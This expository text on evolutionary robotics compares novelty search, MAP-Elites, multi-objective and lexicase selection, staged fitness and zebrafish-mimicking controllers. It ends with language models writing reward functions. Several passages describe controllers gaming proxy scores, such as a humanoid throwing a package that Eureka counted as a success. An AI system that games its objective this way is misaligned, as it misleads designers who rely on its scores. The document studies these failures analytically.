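A search that rewards only novelty does not select for improvements to a controller that already works. If novelty is measured by end position, a robot that reaches the goal faster than an earlier one but stops in the same place does not count as novel. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged this in 2008 and suggested finding an approximate solution with novelty search, then refining it with a search that rewards progress towards the objective.

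Others combine novelty and fitness from the start. Gomes and colleagues tested two such methods on the charging task. One, proposed by Cuccu and Gomez in 2011, rescales both numbers so that the lowest value in the population becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then selects for a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × fitness + w × novelty

Gomes and colleagues tried three values for the novelty weight w and chose 0.75, so novelty counted three times as much as fitness. Cuccu and Gomez had already found that combining novelty and fitness worked better than using either alone in a deceptive task where a robot had to push a box.

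The other method uses fitness as a minimum requirement. Controllers below a threshold get a score of zero, and those above it are ranked by novelty alone. The threshold starts at the lowest possible fitness. In each generation it moves a quarter of the way towards the population's median fitness if the median is higher, and otherwise stays the same. With a threshold of 0.20 and a median of 0.40, for example, the next threshold is 0.25. The search can therefore explore freely at first, but later it rewards novelty only in controllers that perform reasonably well.

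Both methods made up for the loss in performance caused by the two extra numbers. They did significantly better than pure novelty search with the longer characterisation, and about as well with the simple one. They covered the same range of behaviours as pure novelty search but spent less time on swarms that died.

Woolley and Stanley warn that bringing the objective back can bring back the deception. If the score penalises the intermediate steps, giving it even a small weight makes those steps less likely to be selected. Gomes and colleagues saw no sign of this in the charging task, where both combinations consistently reached high scores, but that is one task, and they chose their settings after trying several others. The right balance presumably depends on how deceptive the score is, which the designer seldom knows.

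Woolley and Stanley instead let a person guide the search. The person watches a set of behaviours, selects the promising ones, and chooses whether the computer breeds from them, runs a short novelty search to produce new variations, or improves them for the objective. On the maze tasks, this needed between a third and a quarter of the effort of pure novelty search. It was also eight to ten times faster in elapsed time, including the time the person spent choosing. A person can recognise a useful intermediate step without being able to write a formula for it. But choosing becomes tiring, and watching a half-hour fish simulation takes much longer than watching a robot cross a maze.

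A diverse population may also not be enough when the designer wants one versatile robot. In *Curiosity Search*, every method's population explored the entire maze, but some populations did so through specialists that each covered only part of it. The Curiosity Search method rewards each robot for doing new things during its own lifetime. It produced better individual explorers than novelty search, and combining the two worked better still. The same problem applies to any intended behaviour with several parts. A population can be diverse because some robots follow well, some lead well and some keep to the walls, without any single robot combining these behaviours as a zebrafish does.

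### A wrong score stays wrong

None of these methods can correct a score that is highest for the wrong behaviour. Suppose a diverse search with Floreano and Urzelai's legged robot finds both a walker and a dancer. If the dancer scores higher because its motors are slightly busier, a designer who picks the top scorer will still choose the dancer.

Pure novelty search selects without a task score, which seems to avoid this problem, but the designer still needs a way to recognise success. This was simple in the maze, where Lehman and Stanley accepted any robot that stopped within five units of the goal. A robot can hardly pass that test without doing the intended task. There is no such test for walking well or swimming like a fish, so the designer has to use a proxy again when choosing from the archive.

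Diversity can still help a designer notice that a score is wrong. Someone looking through a varied set of robots may spot one that does the intended thing despite a mediocre score, like Trianni and López-Ibáñez's wall-followers. The designer still has to choose that robot or rewrite the score.

The characterisation limits what such a set contains. The August zebrafish runs compared behaviours by the five similarities in the biomimetism score, so two robots with similar values on all five counted as nearly the same, even if only one of them swam in loops.

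## Did diversity help in the later zebrafish experiments?

After their August 2018 study, Cazenille and colleagues ran two more zebrafish studies, each with more than three times as many tests per run. In November 2018, plain CMA-ES beat every version with diversity objectives on the harder forms of the task. In 2019, a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps the best controller found for each of many kinds of behaviour, beat CMA-ES by a small margin. Both studies changed much besides the search method, so neither shows why the August robot became a follower.

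### From one simulated fish to five

In the November study, Cazenille and colleagues again used groups of five, but each group had one, three or five simulated fish, and the rest were recordings of real fish. A single evolved network controlled all the simulated fish. With one simulated fish, the task is much like the one in the August study, because the rest of the group already swims realistically and the simulated fish only has to blend in. With five, there are no real fish to follow, so the network has to produce the movement of the whole group.

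The five-fish version is also a stricter test. No recorded fish contribute to the histograms, so the controller alone determines the biomimetism score, the team's 0-to-1 measure of resemblance to real groups. Every companion can also respond, so a simulated fish can lead as well as follow.

The team compared five evolutionary set-ups, all of which rewarded the biomimetism score:

- CMA-ES with the score alone
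- NSGA-III with the score, genotypic diversity and behavioural diversity, as in August
- NSGA-III with the score and novelty, measured against an archive of earlier controllers
- NSGA-III with the score and two partial averages, one for spacing and polarisation, the other for linear speed and position in the tank
- NSGA-III with the score and four separate marks, for spacing, linear speed, polarisation and position

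Each set-up ran ten times, with a population of 120 for 500 generations. Each run therefore tested 60,000 controllers, compared with 18,000 in August.

In a sixth method, the team used no evolution and instead trained the same kind of network on the recordings to predict how the real fish changed speed and direction at each time step. This supervised method did worse than evolution. Cazenille and colleagues point out that it treats every time step separately, while evolution scores the whole path. A network that is nearly right at each step can still drift, over half an hour, into situations that never occurred in the recordings. Prediction error per step is also a proxy, and in this experiment it was a worse one than the biomimetism score.

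With one simulated fish, all five evolutionary set-ups scored within the range of real groups on every measure except polarisation. This is a modest result because the four recordings in each group raised its scores and the real groups varied widely. The version with one simulated fish is therefore too easy a test to tell the methods apart.

With three or five simulated fish, every method scored significantly below the real groups. CMA-ES had the best total score for both group sizes. In groups of five, it also scored highest on spacing, linear speed and position, while the version with two partial averages did best on polarisation. The version with four separate marks had the lowest total of the evolutionary methods. The simulated fish spent too much time in the corners of the tank, even though the score included position. This was most noticeable with three simulated fish, and under three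 of the NSGA-III set-ups, including the one with August's diversity objectives.

### What had changed since August

In August, Cazenille and colleagues concluded that taking diversity into account improved the scores of the best controllers. The November results do not support this conclusion. CMA-ES did acceptably in the version closest to August's and came first in the harder versions. But the two studies differ in several ways, and the 2019 study differs from both.

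| | August 2018 | November 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fish in a group of five | 1 | 1, 3 or 5 | 5 |
| Network inputs | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Hidden units | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Features in the score | Spacing, linear speed, angular speed, polarisation, wall distance | Spacing, linear speed, angular speed, polarisation, position in the tank | Spacing, linear speed, polarisation, position in the tank |
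| Tests per run | 18,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Highest total score | NSGA-III with diversity objectives | CMA-ES, with 3 or 5 simulated fish | CVT-MAP-Elites |

The new inputs gave the network each neighbour's swimming speed relative to the robot, which was useful because the robot had been outrunning the group. The August network had no such input. It had to infer its neighbours' speeds from their distances, with no memory of their previous positions.

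The larger budget probably mattered as well, since the 18,000 tests in August were few for CMA-ES to optimise a network of that size. If the budget explains the difference, the August follower was partly the result of stopping evolution too early, and calling it a local optimum was premature. Rerunning the August experiment with 60,000 tests would show how much the budget contributed, but the team reports no such run.

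These results don't show that diversity objectives do harm. The November comparison, like the August one, changed both the algorithm and the objectives, so the loss may not be due to diversity.

### How MAP-Elites keeps unusual controllers

For the 2019 study, the team replaced diversity objectives with a different mechanism. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune had introduced an algorithm called MAP-Elites in 2015, and it has become the most popular quality-diversity algorithm. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, describe how it works:

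1. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour, such as a robot's speed and how often it turns. Together they form the feature space, in which every behaviour is a point.
2. The designer divides this space into cells with a regular grid.
3. The computer tests a batch of random controllers and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two controllers belong in the same cell, only the one with the higher fitness stays.
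4. The computer picks one of the stored controllers at random, each with the same probability, and mutates a copy.
5. It tests the mutant and finds the right cell for it, which may be far from its parent's. The mutant stays if the cell is empty or if it beats the controller already there.
6. The computer repeats the last two steps, often millions of times.

The stored controllers serve as both the population and the final result. A controller competes only with others that behave similarly, and if it is the best of its kind, a low score doesn't reduce its chance of becoming a parent. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) identifies this local competition as the core of the method. The grid is only one way to arrange it, and an ordinary genetic algorithm can create the same kind of competition by adjusting each solution's fitness before selection.

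In the invented example from earlier, ordinary selection tended to discard the looser fish follower, whose spacing mark was 0.80, in favour of the tight follower, whose mark was 0.95. Suppose there is a cell boundary at a spacing mark of 0.9 and the two controllers are otherwise in the same part of the feature space. The looser follower then has its own cell and produces as many mutants as the tight one. It keeps its place, as the designer wants, until a better controller of the same kind appears.

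If the boundary is at 0.75 instead, both followers fall in the same cell and the search discards the looser one. The benefit depends on whether the cells separate the controllers that the search needs to keep apart.

### Thirty-two cells instead of a million

A grid becomes unmanageable as the number of features grows. The 2019 study used four features, and with 32 divisions for each, a grid would have 32⁴, or 1,048,576, cells. The paper gives 33,554,432, which is 32⁵, the figure for five features. A run of 60,000 tests could fill at most 6% of a million cells. Most new controllers would land in empty cells and face no competition, so there would be little selection for quality.

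CVT-MAP-Elites avoids this by letting the designer choose the total number of cells directly. CVT stands for centroidal Voronoi tessellation, which divides a space around a set of centre points so that each cell contains everything closer to its own centre than to any other. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a system that evolves computer programs, also uses this variant and mentions Lloyd's algorithm as a way to place the centres. The algorithm starts with rough positions, assigns each point in the space to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of the points assigned to it, and repeats until the centres are evenly spread. The search then runs exactly as in MAP-Elites.

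In the standard version, the centres do not move once the search begins. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) criticises this because fixed centres may not suit the behaviours the search later finds.

Cazenille and colleagues used 32 cells because that number produced the best results of those they tried. This is coarse, since dividing each of four features in two already gives 16 cells.

Their four features were the same four that make up the score: spacing, linear speed, polarisation and position in the tank. Each is a distribution, so the algorithm presumably compared controllers by their similarity marks, which are enough to calculate the total score. Cully and Demiris describe features as strongly aligned with the score when the score can be calculated from them, as when the features are a robot's position in a maze and the score is its distance from the exit. In the fish study, this alignment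 means that the cells preserve controllers with different strengths. One cell might hold a controller with excellent spacing and poor polarisation, and another the reverse.

### A lead of 0.02

The 2019 experiments simulated all five fish. The network had the same 20 inputs as in November but only 10 hidden units. Cazenille and colleagues write that this followed their earlier work, although both earlier networks had 100. The smaller network had about 220 connection weights instead of 2,200, so CMA-ES had to estimate roughly 24,000 relationships between weights instead of 2.4 million, a much easier task than it had in August.

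CVT-MAP-Elites began with 6,000 random controllers and then tested 450 batches of 120, for a total of 60,000. CMA-ES had the same number of tests, and the team ran each method ten times. The best controller from CVT-MAP-Elites scored 0.724 and the best from CMA-ES scored 0.704. The difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.0227).

A lead of 0.02 in the total is small but not negligible. If all four similarities started at 0.704, raising just one to about 0.79 would produce that lead. Both methods still scored lower than the groups of real fish.

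If the ten values for each method came from the best controllers of ten separate runs, the p-value is evidence that CVT-MAP-Elites tends to do better. If they came from ten simulations of a single controller, it shows only that one controller beat another. The paper mentions ten trials but doesn't make clear which kind they were. CVT-MAP-Elites also had an advantage because the team chose its 32-cell setting by results and describes no similar tuning for CMA-ES. The gap between the methods is narrow enough that a few attempts at tuning could account for part of it.

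According to the paper's introduction, CVT-MAP-Elites also outperformed NSGA-III, but the experiments compare it only with CMA-ES. The best scores from 2018 can't replace the missing comparison, because the networks were larger and the score had different terms.

The paths also differed. In the plotted examples, the fish from CMA-ES made small, regular shaking movements, while those from CVT-MAP-Elites swam more smoothly. This is encouraging, but each example shows one fish for one minute, and neither the score nor the cells included angular speed, so nothing selected directly for smooth turning. Both methods still produced small loops, and neither matched the angular speeds of real fish. If the loops barely affect the four marks, the cells can't separate controllers that loop from those that don't.

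### Following the group or following the wall

In 2019, the CMA-ES controllers tended to follow the walls rather than stay together. They scored higher than the CVT-MAP-Elites controllers on position in the tank, but lower on spacing and polarisation. In August, the same algorithm had produced a robot that stuck to the group but did badly at nearly everything else.

The easy behaviour may depend on what the simulation supplies. In August it supplied four real fish, and a robot could pick up many of their habits just by staying with them. With five simulated fish, there is no such group at the start. If all five turn towards one another, they may gather in one place and stay there. The wall is the only dependable thing left in the tank. It is always in the same place, and two inputs are dedicated to it. Each fish can learn to follow it without help from the others, and following it scores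 well for position because real zebrafish spend most of their time near the walls.

This is only a hypothesis, and the November results do not fully fit it. Controllers evolved with CMA-ES also drove groups of five simulated fish in November, and they had the best spacing of all the evolutionary methods. But CMA-ES was compared with NSGA-III in November and with CVT-MAP-Elites in 2019, so the two rankings are not directly comparable. The network was also a tenth of its earlier size, which may have left too few units for a controller to handle both walls and neighbours. The August score measured distance to the nearest wall, while the later one measured where in the tank the fish were, so the two may reward wall-following differently.

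A direct test would vary only the number of replayed fish, keeping the network, score and budget the same, and record which behaviour the early generations learn first. The November study varied that number, but Cazenille and colleagues do not discuss whether the favoured behaviour changed with it. If the hypothesis is right, a designer can't predict the easy behaviour from the fitness function alone. Replacing recorded companions with simulated ones would make the test more realistic, but it would also change which shortcut the search finds first.

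### Do quality-diversity algorithms find better solutions elsewhere?

The fish studies don't compare their algorithm with an otherwise identical one that keeps 32 controllers regardless of behaviour and replaces the worst whenever a new one scores higher. That comparison would test whether keeping 32 kinds of behaviour helps. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) analysed such a pair of algorithms mathematically in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*. Their two algorithms have the same population size, mutations and number of random starting solutions, and differ only in which solutions compete.

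One problem Qian and colleagues studied is choosing at most k items from a larger set to get the greatest total benefit, when each further item tends to add less than the one before. This happens when placing a limited number of sensors, because a new sensor partly covers ground that others already cover. MAP-Elites used the number of chosen items as its feature, so it stored the best selection of each size. In the standard case, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For the algorithm without cells, they constructed a case where the expected time to reach roughly half of the best value grows exponentially.

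The stored selections are starting points for finding better ones. The best choice of three sensors is a good start for a choice of four, but it scores lower than most choices of four, so an algorithm that compares selections of all sizes with each other tends to discard it. Qian and colleagues proved a similar advantage for set cover, where the aim is to cover a list of elements with the collection of sets that has the lowest total weight. A year earlier, Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, had shown that MAP-Elites can find the network of lowest total weight connecting a set of points in polynomial time, if its feature is the number of separate pieces in the network.

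These proofs show that cells alone can determine whether a search succeeds. But in each case the mathematicians chose a feature that breaks the problem into a sensible series of steps, and nobody knows of such a feature for swimming like a zebrafish.

Robot experiments also suggest that diversity helps in mazes. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) compared MAP-Elites with a genetic algorithm that picked parents and mutated them in much the same way but kept only the top scorers. Each algorithm had 20 runs of a million tests in a simulated maze with dead ends. MAP-Elites typically reached the goal, which scores 0, while the genetic algorithm got stuck with a median score of −12.11.

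Coiffard and colleagues also varied the features. MAP-Elites reached the goal within 200,000 tests when it used the robot's final position, but needed about 900,000 when it used average readings from the robot's laser range sensors. It did not reach the goal when it used the share of time the robot's bumpers touched a wall. The algorithm, the maze and the score were the same throughout, so a poor choice of features alone removed the benefit. They also had a network learn the features from recordings of the robot's sensor readings. This approach solved the maze within 500,000 tests, and the designer does not have to choose the features.

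In the maze, the robot's final position is strongly aligned with its distance to the goal, as the fish features were with the biomimetism score. This alignment helped in the maze because the goal was correct. Alignment is less useful when the score leaves something out, because the features then leave out the same thing.

For tasks such as running, where the score is less misleading, the evidence is mixed. MAP-Elites spreads its tests over every kind of behaviour, including many that will never be best. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (Templier, Grillotti and colleagues, 2024) compared it with an evolution strategy, the family of algorithms that includes CMA-ES, on a simulated two-legged walker. The evolution strategy spent nearly all its tests on a few ways of walking and found a better walker than MAP-Elites. The November fish results may have a similar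 explanation, if the task with five fish was less deceptive than August's and depended more on gradual improvement.

Some diversity seems to help even when the designer wants only the highest score. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) searched automatically for good rules about which solutions an algorithm should keep, and judged the rules only by the fitness they led to. On a two-legged walker, the resulting algorithm still kept about 40% as much diversity as MAP-Elites, while a standard genetic algorithm kept less than 10% and reached lower fitness. *CodeEvolve* reports similar evidence from mathematical problems such as packing circles into a square, where CVT-MAP-Elites did better than either a grid or a population that simply kept the top scorers.

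In the closest parallel to the fish comparison, *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (September 2026), Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud started with a network they had already trained on a large collection of robot movements. A list of 50 numbers determines which behaviour the network produces, so a search only has to find those numbers instead of thousands of weights. They used this smaller search to compare CMA-ES with CMA-ME, which combines CMA-ES with the cells of MAP-Elites. CMA-ME reached a higher maximum fitness on all their tasks, which included walking, mazes and handling a cube.

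Bendib and colleagues conclude that diversity helped the search escape local optima. Both methods generate candidates with CMA-ES, so comparing them gives better evidence for this than the fish studies do. However, the plain version was a single CMA-ES search, and restarting it from a new position whenever it stopped improving might have closed some of the gap without any cells.

The same study also found that all the quality-diversity algorithms tested scored close to zero on the hardest tasks when they searched the weights of an ordinary network directly. Holding a cube takes an approach, a grasp and a lift in the right order, and random changes to thousands of weights almost never produce that sequence. Cells can preserve a useful intermediate step only after a mutation has produced it.

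Even then, the algorithm may not rate the step as useful. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) evolved the bodies and controllers of small soft robots together. They had already trained controllers for all 1,305,840 possible bodies, so they knew roughly how good each one could become. MAP-Elites, which sorted the robots by their numbers of active and passive blocks, found a near-optimal robot in 22 of 100 runs. An algorithm that keeps diversity by protecting newer lineages from older ones did so in 17, and the two algorithms' final scores did not differ significantly.

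In 38 of its 100 runs, MAP-Elites finished with a body that could have been brought closer to a better one by changing a single block. The search could make such changes, but a controller adapted to one body usually works badly in another, so the new robot scored poorly at first and lost to the robot already in its cell. Robots in a cell compete on their current scores, so a new robot with potential survives only if its cell is empty or holds a weak robot. With 32 broad cells, as in the fish study, many new robots would compete against one whose controller had already had thousands of tests in which to improve.

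## Can the objectives be changed so that the easy behaviour no longer wins?

Diversity rewards and MAP-Elites preserve unusual controllers without changing the task score. A designer can also change the score itself, usually by adding knowledge about the task. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* notes that such knowledge can usually overcome both deception and the bootstrap problem, but that the method then depends on the designer's expertise. Trianni and López-Ibáñez add that much past research hid how much work it took to find the right fitness function. They recommend using separate objectives to reduce this work.

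### Three uses for several objectives

Sometimes the designer wants several things that conflict, such as speed and clearance in the corridor, and doesn't know in advance which compromise is best.

In other tasks, nobody can measure the goal at all. The designer can then use several proxies, each covering one aspect of the intended behaviour, and expect a good controller to do fairly well on all of them. This way, the designer doesn't have to decide how much each proxy should count.

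A task may also have a good measure of success that does not guide the search towards better solutions. Trianni and López-Ibáñez suggest splitting that measure into parts or adding a helper objective, which the designer ignores when choosing the final controller. They classify both this approach and the use of proxies as process helpers, and the search for a compromise as a goal refiner.

They tested each use in a simulated experiment, with 20 runs for every condition. All runs used the same evolutionary algorithm except for the selection step, which makes the comparisons cleaner than those in the zebrafish studies.

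The multi-objective runs selected controllers by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of controllers dominates. With two objectives, this size is an area. A controller that scores 0.7 on both objectives dominates an area of 0.49. A second controller with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 has a lower average, but it is still worth keeping because it adds 0.06 to the area.

In the corridor, separate objectives produced the wall-followers. The other two experiments dealt with a local optimum and a bootstrap problem.

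### Robots that huddled instead of flocking

In the flocking experiment, ten robots started at random positions within a circle of radius 1 metre. Trianni and López-Ibáñez used two proxies for flocking:

- motion, the distance that the centre of the group moved, divided by the furthest that one robot could have driven in the same time
- cohesion, 1 minus the robots' average distance from the centre at the end, divided by the largest distance tolerated (or 0 if the result is negative)

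Both proxies measure the whole group. If the robots split into two halves that drive in opposite directions, the group's centre stays where it is and every robot ends up far from it. Both proxies penalise this, unlike the local score that Ramos and colleagues tried.

The single-objective runs maximised a weighted sum of motion and cohesion, as in the corridor. The weight on motion, γ, was 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8. Low values drew the search towards groups that packed together and did not move. Some runs still produced such groups at 0.8, where motion counted four times as much as cohesion.

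These invented scores show how that can happen:

| Group | Motion | Cohesion | Sum with γ = 0.5 | Sum with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless huddle | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Robots that drive but cannot align | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Flock | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Robots that start driving before they can align go in different directions. The group's centre hardly moves, so they gain little for motion and lose a lot of cohesion. With either weight, this first step from a huddle towards a flock lowers the sum. When the objectives are separate, the scattered robots score higher on motion than the huddle, so the huddle doesn't dominate them. Selection can then keep them long enough for alignment to evolve.

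The flock has the highest sum in both columns, so in this example the score ranks the behaviours correctly and the search is at fault. The experiment also suggests that the search is at fault, because the best single-objective runs reached about the same levels of motion and cohesion as the best multi-objective runs, but did so much less reliably. With γ at 0.5, multi-objective search reached most combinations of motion and cohesion in at least 12 more runs out of 20 than single-objective search did. All 20 multi-objective runs produced at least one group with reasonably good scores on both. The designer still had to discard the rest of the front, which included huddles and groups that broke apart.

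### Beacons that one robot cannot switch off

In the third experiment, six robots had to switch off 18 beacons in a circular arena with a radius of 6 metres. A beacon went out only when enough robots were within 25 centimetres of it at the same time. The score was the share of beacons switched off, which made the goal clear but gave no credit for a near miss.

When two robots were enough, several single-objective runs scored zero for many generations until a controller succeeded by chance, and then their scores rose quickly. When three robots were needed, most runs stayed at or near zero, and only a minority found a working strategy.

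Trianni and López-Ibáñez added a helper objective, the average share of the beacons that each robot visited. Robots that stop at the first beacon they reach and never leave can deadlock, with all six waiting at different beacons. Rewarding visits makes this less likely, but it can also produce robots that tour the arena without ever waiting for a partner. Such a robot earns 0.67 for exploration if it visits 12 beacons, even if it switches off none. In a weighted sum, that score could outweigh real success at the task, but a separate exploration objective cannot remove the best collaborators from the Pareto front.

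With the helper objective, every run of the three-robot version produced a suitable controller. The helper made no substantial difference in the two-robot version, where the search could succeed without it.

Separate objectives are not always better. Trianni and López-Ibáñez found that single-objective search had a slight advantage when a good score was available, because it did not spread its effort over a Pareto front. They also cite an earlier experiment, on guarding another robot while collecting objects, in which separate objectives performed no better than weighted sums, although the weighted sums took more computation because the search had to be run once for every weight.

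Selection also weakens as the number of objectives grows. If two controllers have independent random scores, the first dominates the second with probability one in four on two objectives, but only one in 32 on five. With five objectives, then, neither controller dominates the other in most pairs. This may help explain why the zebrafish runs with five objectives had the lowest total score of the evolutionary methods in November 2018.

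### Selecting on one part at a time

Lexicase selection can handle many objectives because it does not rely on dominance. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, argue that it can solve deceptive problems without any reward for diversity if the designer splits the task score into enough parts. It chooses a parent like this:

1. Put the objectives in random order.
2. Keep only the controllers with the best value on the first objective.
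3. Among those, keep only the best on the next objective, and continue until one controller remains or the objectives run out.
4. Shuffle the objectives again before choosing the next parent.

Of the two invented fish followers, the tight one was better at spacing, the looser one at linear speed, and they were equal on the other three features. Lexicase would therefore choose the tight follower if spacing came up before linear speed, and the looser one otherwise. Each would become a parent half the time, although the tight follower had the higher total score.

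Many tasks have only one score, so Boldi and colleagues split it up by where or when the robot earned it. In their maze, a robot earned points for moving towards the goal and lost points for moving away. They split the maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions and made the points from each region a separate objective.

Suppose robots are scored separately in three regions: near the start, along a detour and beyond the detour. One robot drives into a dead end and scores 5, 0 and 0. A second robot takes the detour and scores 2, −4 and 1. Selection on the total favours the first robot, by 5 to −1. Lexicase selects the second robot if the third region comes first in the random order, which happens a third of the time.

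Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times, with the same number of tests and the same mutations. Selection on the undivided score never reached the goal in the deceptive maze. MAP-Elites reached it, and lexicase with a divided score found the best solution sooner. They also tried the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. The problem is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. Lexicase with 16 or 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

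These results weaken the case for an explicit diversity reward, but the method still used some of the same knowledge. Its regions were based on the robot's position, which MAP-Elites also used to sort robots, so choosing regions is much like choosing a behaviour characterisation. Boldi and colleagues partly answered this objection by splitting the maze score by time period instead, for example into the points earned in each quarter of the test. This split requires no knowledge of the maze and still performed competitively. In a second task, where the aim was to cover the whole maze with controllers that used little energy, the benefit depended on how the score was split and could disappear when it was split by time.

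*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports further evidence that lexicase explores well. On diagnostic problems, lexicase did better than tournament selection, in which a few randomly chosen candidates compete on their total score. This comparison doesn't show whether lexicase is better than MAP-Elites.

*DALex* (2024) explains that when scores are finely graded, selection may stop after a single objective because exact ties are rare. Each parent is then the best at one objective, however badly it does on the others. A fish controller with the best spacing would be chosen whenever spacing came first, or one time in five, even if it swam in circles. It could not take over the population, but selection would keep breeding from it. A variant called epsilon-lexicase reduces the problem by treating nearly equal scores as tied.

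Lexicase and Pareto selection can only use what the original score already measures. If no part of that score responds to looping, selecting on the parts separately will not remove the loops.

### Walking first, gathering later

Staged fitness changes how robots are scored during evolution. Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, compare it to learning to walk before learning to run. The designer hopes that a skill evolved in the first stage will make the second stage achievable.

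Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza (2025), in *How to Evolve Aggregation in Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, tried changing the objectives for five simulated four-legged robots that had to gather while walking. In an earlier experiment that rewarded walking and gathering at the same time, the robots learned to walk but not to gather. Walking was easier because a robot can do it regardless of what the others do. The two rewards also differed greatly in size.

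In the new version, the first half of each run rewarded walking only. The second half added a reward for gathering and cut the reward for walking to a tenth. Pagliuca and colleagues kept some reward for walking because controllers that learn one skill after another may lose the first. They also gave each robot a camera that could detect the others up to 8 metres away.

The average score over ten runs was 1,655 just before the switch and 4,445 at the end. The robots nevertheless spread further apart on average, and in most cases they finished in roughly the same cross formation they had started in. The formula suggests why the score could rise anyway. For each robot, the gathering reward was

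7 × exp(−d² / 64)

where d is the average amount, in metres, by which its distances to the others missed a target of 1.5 metres. With d at 4 metres, the robot still gets 78% of the maximum. The second stage paid well for being vaguely in the same area and offered little more for coming together.

The first stage also caused a problem, because some robots learned to gallop, which scored higher for walking but made it harder to coordinate with the others. But one clear benefit of staging was that some robots learned to use all their legs, whereas robots in the earlier experiment had kept at least one leg stretched out for balance.

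A staged score therefore depends on the designer's guess about which skill should come first. Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe an alternative by Mouret and Doncieux that makes each subtask a separate objective, so the skills can evolve in any order. They caution that this method was tested on a task with clearly separate subtasks, which favoured it.

### Harder surroundings and live opponents

The designer can also keep the goal fixed and make the surroundings harder. In *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior* (1997), Gomez and Miikkulainen evolved simulated agents to catch moving prey. They observed that evolving agents on a difficult task often produces mechanical routines, such as moving back and forth, that help an agent cope but don't generalise. They therefore began with easier prey and gradually made the task harder, which produced more effective and more general behaviour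 than evolving on the full task from the start.

Evolving on the easy version can leave the population with too little variation to adapt when the task changes. Gomez and Miikkulainen dealt with this by starting each new stage from varied modifications of the best solution so far. A sudden large increase in difficulty can also bring back the bootstrap problem.

Competition can make the task harder over time without a schedule. In *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) evolved two populations of wheeled robots against each other. A predator scored by catching the prey, and the prey by escaping. As one side improved, the other faced a harder task, and nobody had to define good pursuit.

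The typical failure of co-evolution is cycling. Suppose predators learn to chase, prey respond by circling, predators switch to waiting, and prey then return to an old strategy that the predators can no longer beat. Each change raises the score against current opponents, but neither side gets better overall. A predator that wins half its trials may be excellent or poor, depending on the prey. Nolfi and Floreano found such cycles and reduced them by also testing robots against opponents from earlier generations. Competition can also reward shortcuts. Sims found that tall creatures could win control of a cube by falling on it.

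Delarboulas and colleagues removed the task from the score altogether and rewarded something like curiosity. They grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into states and calculated the entropy

F = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time spent in state i. A robot scores highly if it divides its time among many different states. They acknowledge that a robot could also do this by dancing in front of a wall. In their maze tests, the robots that evolved under this score tended to stay along the walls, since open space always produced the same readings.

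### When a language model writes the reward

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the function that scores a robot's behaviour. Most of this work trains controllers by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a network to collect more reward, instead of evolving a population. The reward function takes the place of the fitness function and can go wrong in the same ways.

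The best-known system, Eureka, evolves the reward functions themselves. The language model GPT-4 writes several candidates as code, the system trains a controller with each, and the model revises the most successful one. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards matched those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the aim of such systems as finding

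R* = arg max F(A(R))

where R is a reward function, A(R) is the controller that results from training with it, and F measures how well that controller does the task. This separates the two roles that a fitness function usually combines, since R guides the search and F defines the goal. A language model can try many versions of R, but *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka still relies on people to supply F.

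The search for a reward function can also get stuck. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows that on some tasks, Eureka's results get worse during the search. Most generated rewards are weighted sums, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later revisions mainly adjust the weights instead of changing what the reward measures.

### A package thrown instead of pushed

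*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy unintended behaviour in a simulated humanoid that was meant to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Eureka recorded a success because its only feedback was numbers such as the success rate, and a thrown package reaches the target just as a pushed one does.

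Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, also shows videos of the robot to a vision-language model, which can interpret images. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one and describes what went wrong. In one round, it detected that the humanoid was leaning its torso on the box instead of using both hands. RDA then rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only in proportion to the weaker of the two hand contacts. If one hand touches the box fully and the other not at all, the average contact is 0.5 but the minimum is 0, so forward motion earns no reward.

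On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though its success rate was slightly lower. Adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82 on two test tasks, so most of the improvement came from that analysis. However, another vision-language model from the same company assigned these scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce behaviour that such models score highly.

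*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared several of these systems, with less encouraging results. Of 67 controllers trained on humanoid tasks, nine scored above 75% on the reward supplied with the benchmark. These nine, all for walking or crawling, moved the robots forward by flailing, and human raters judged all of them unnatural.

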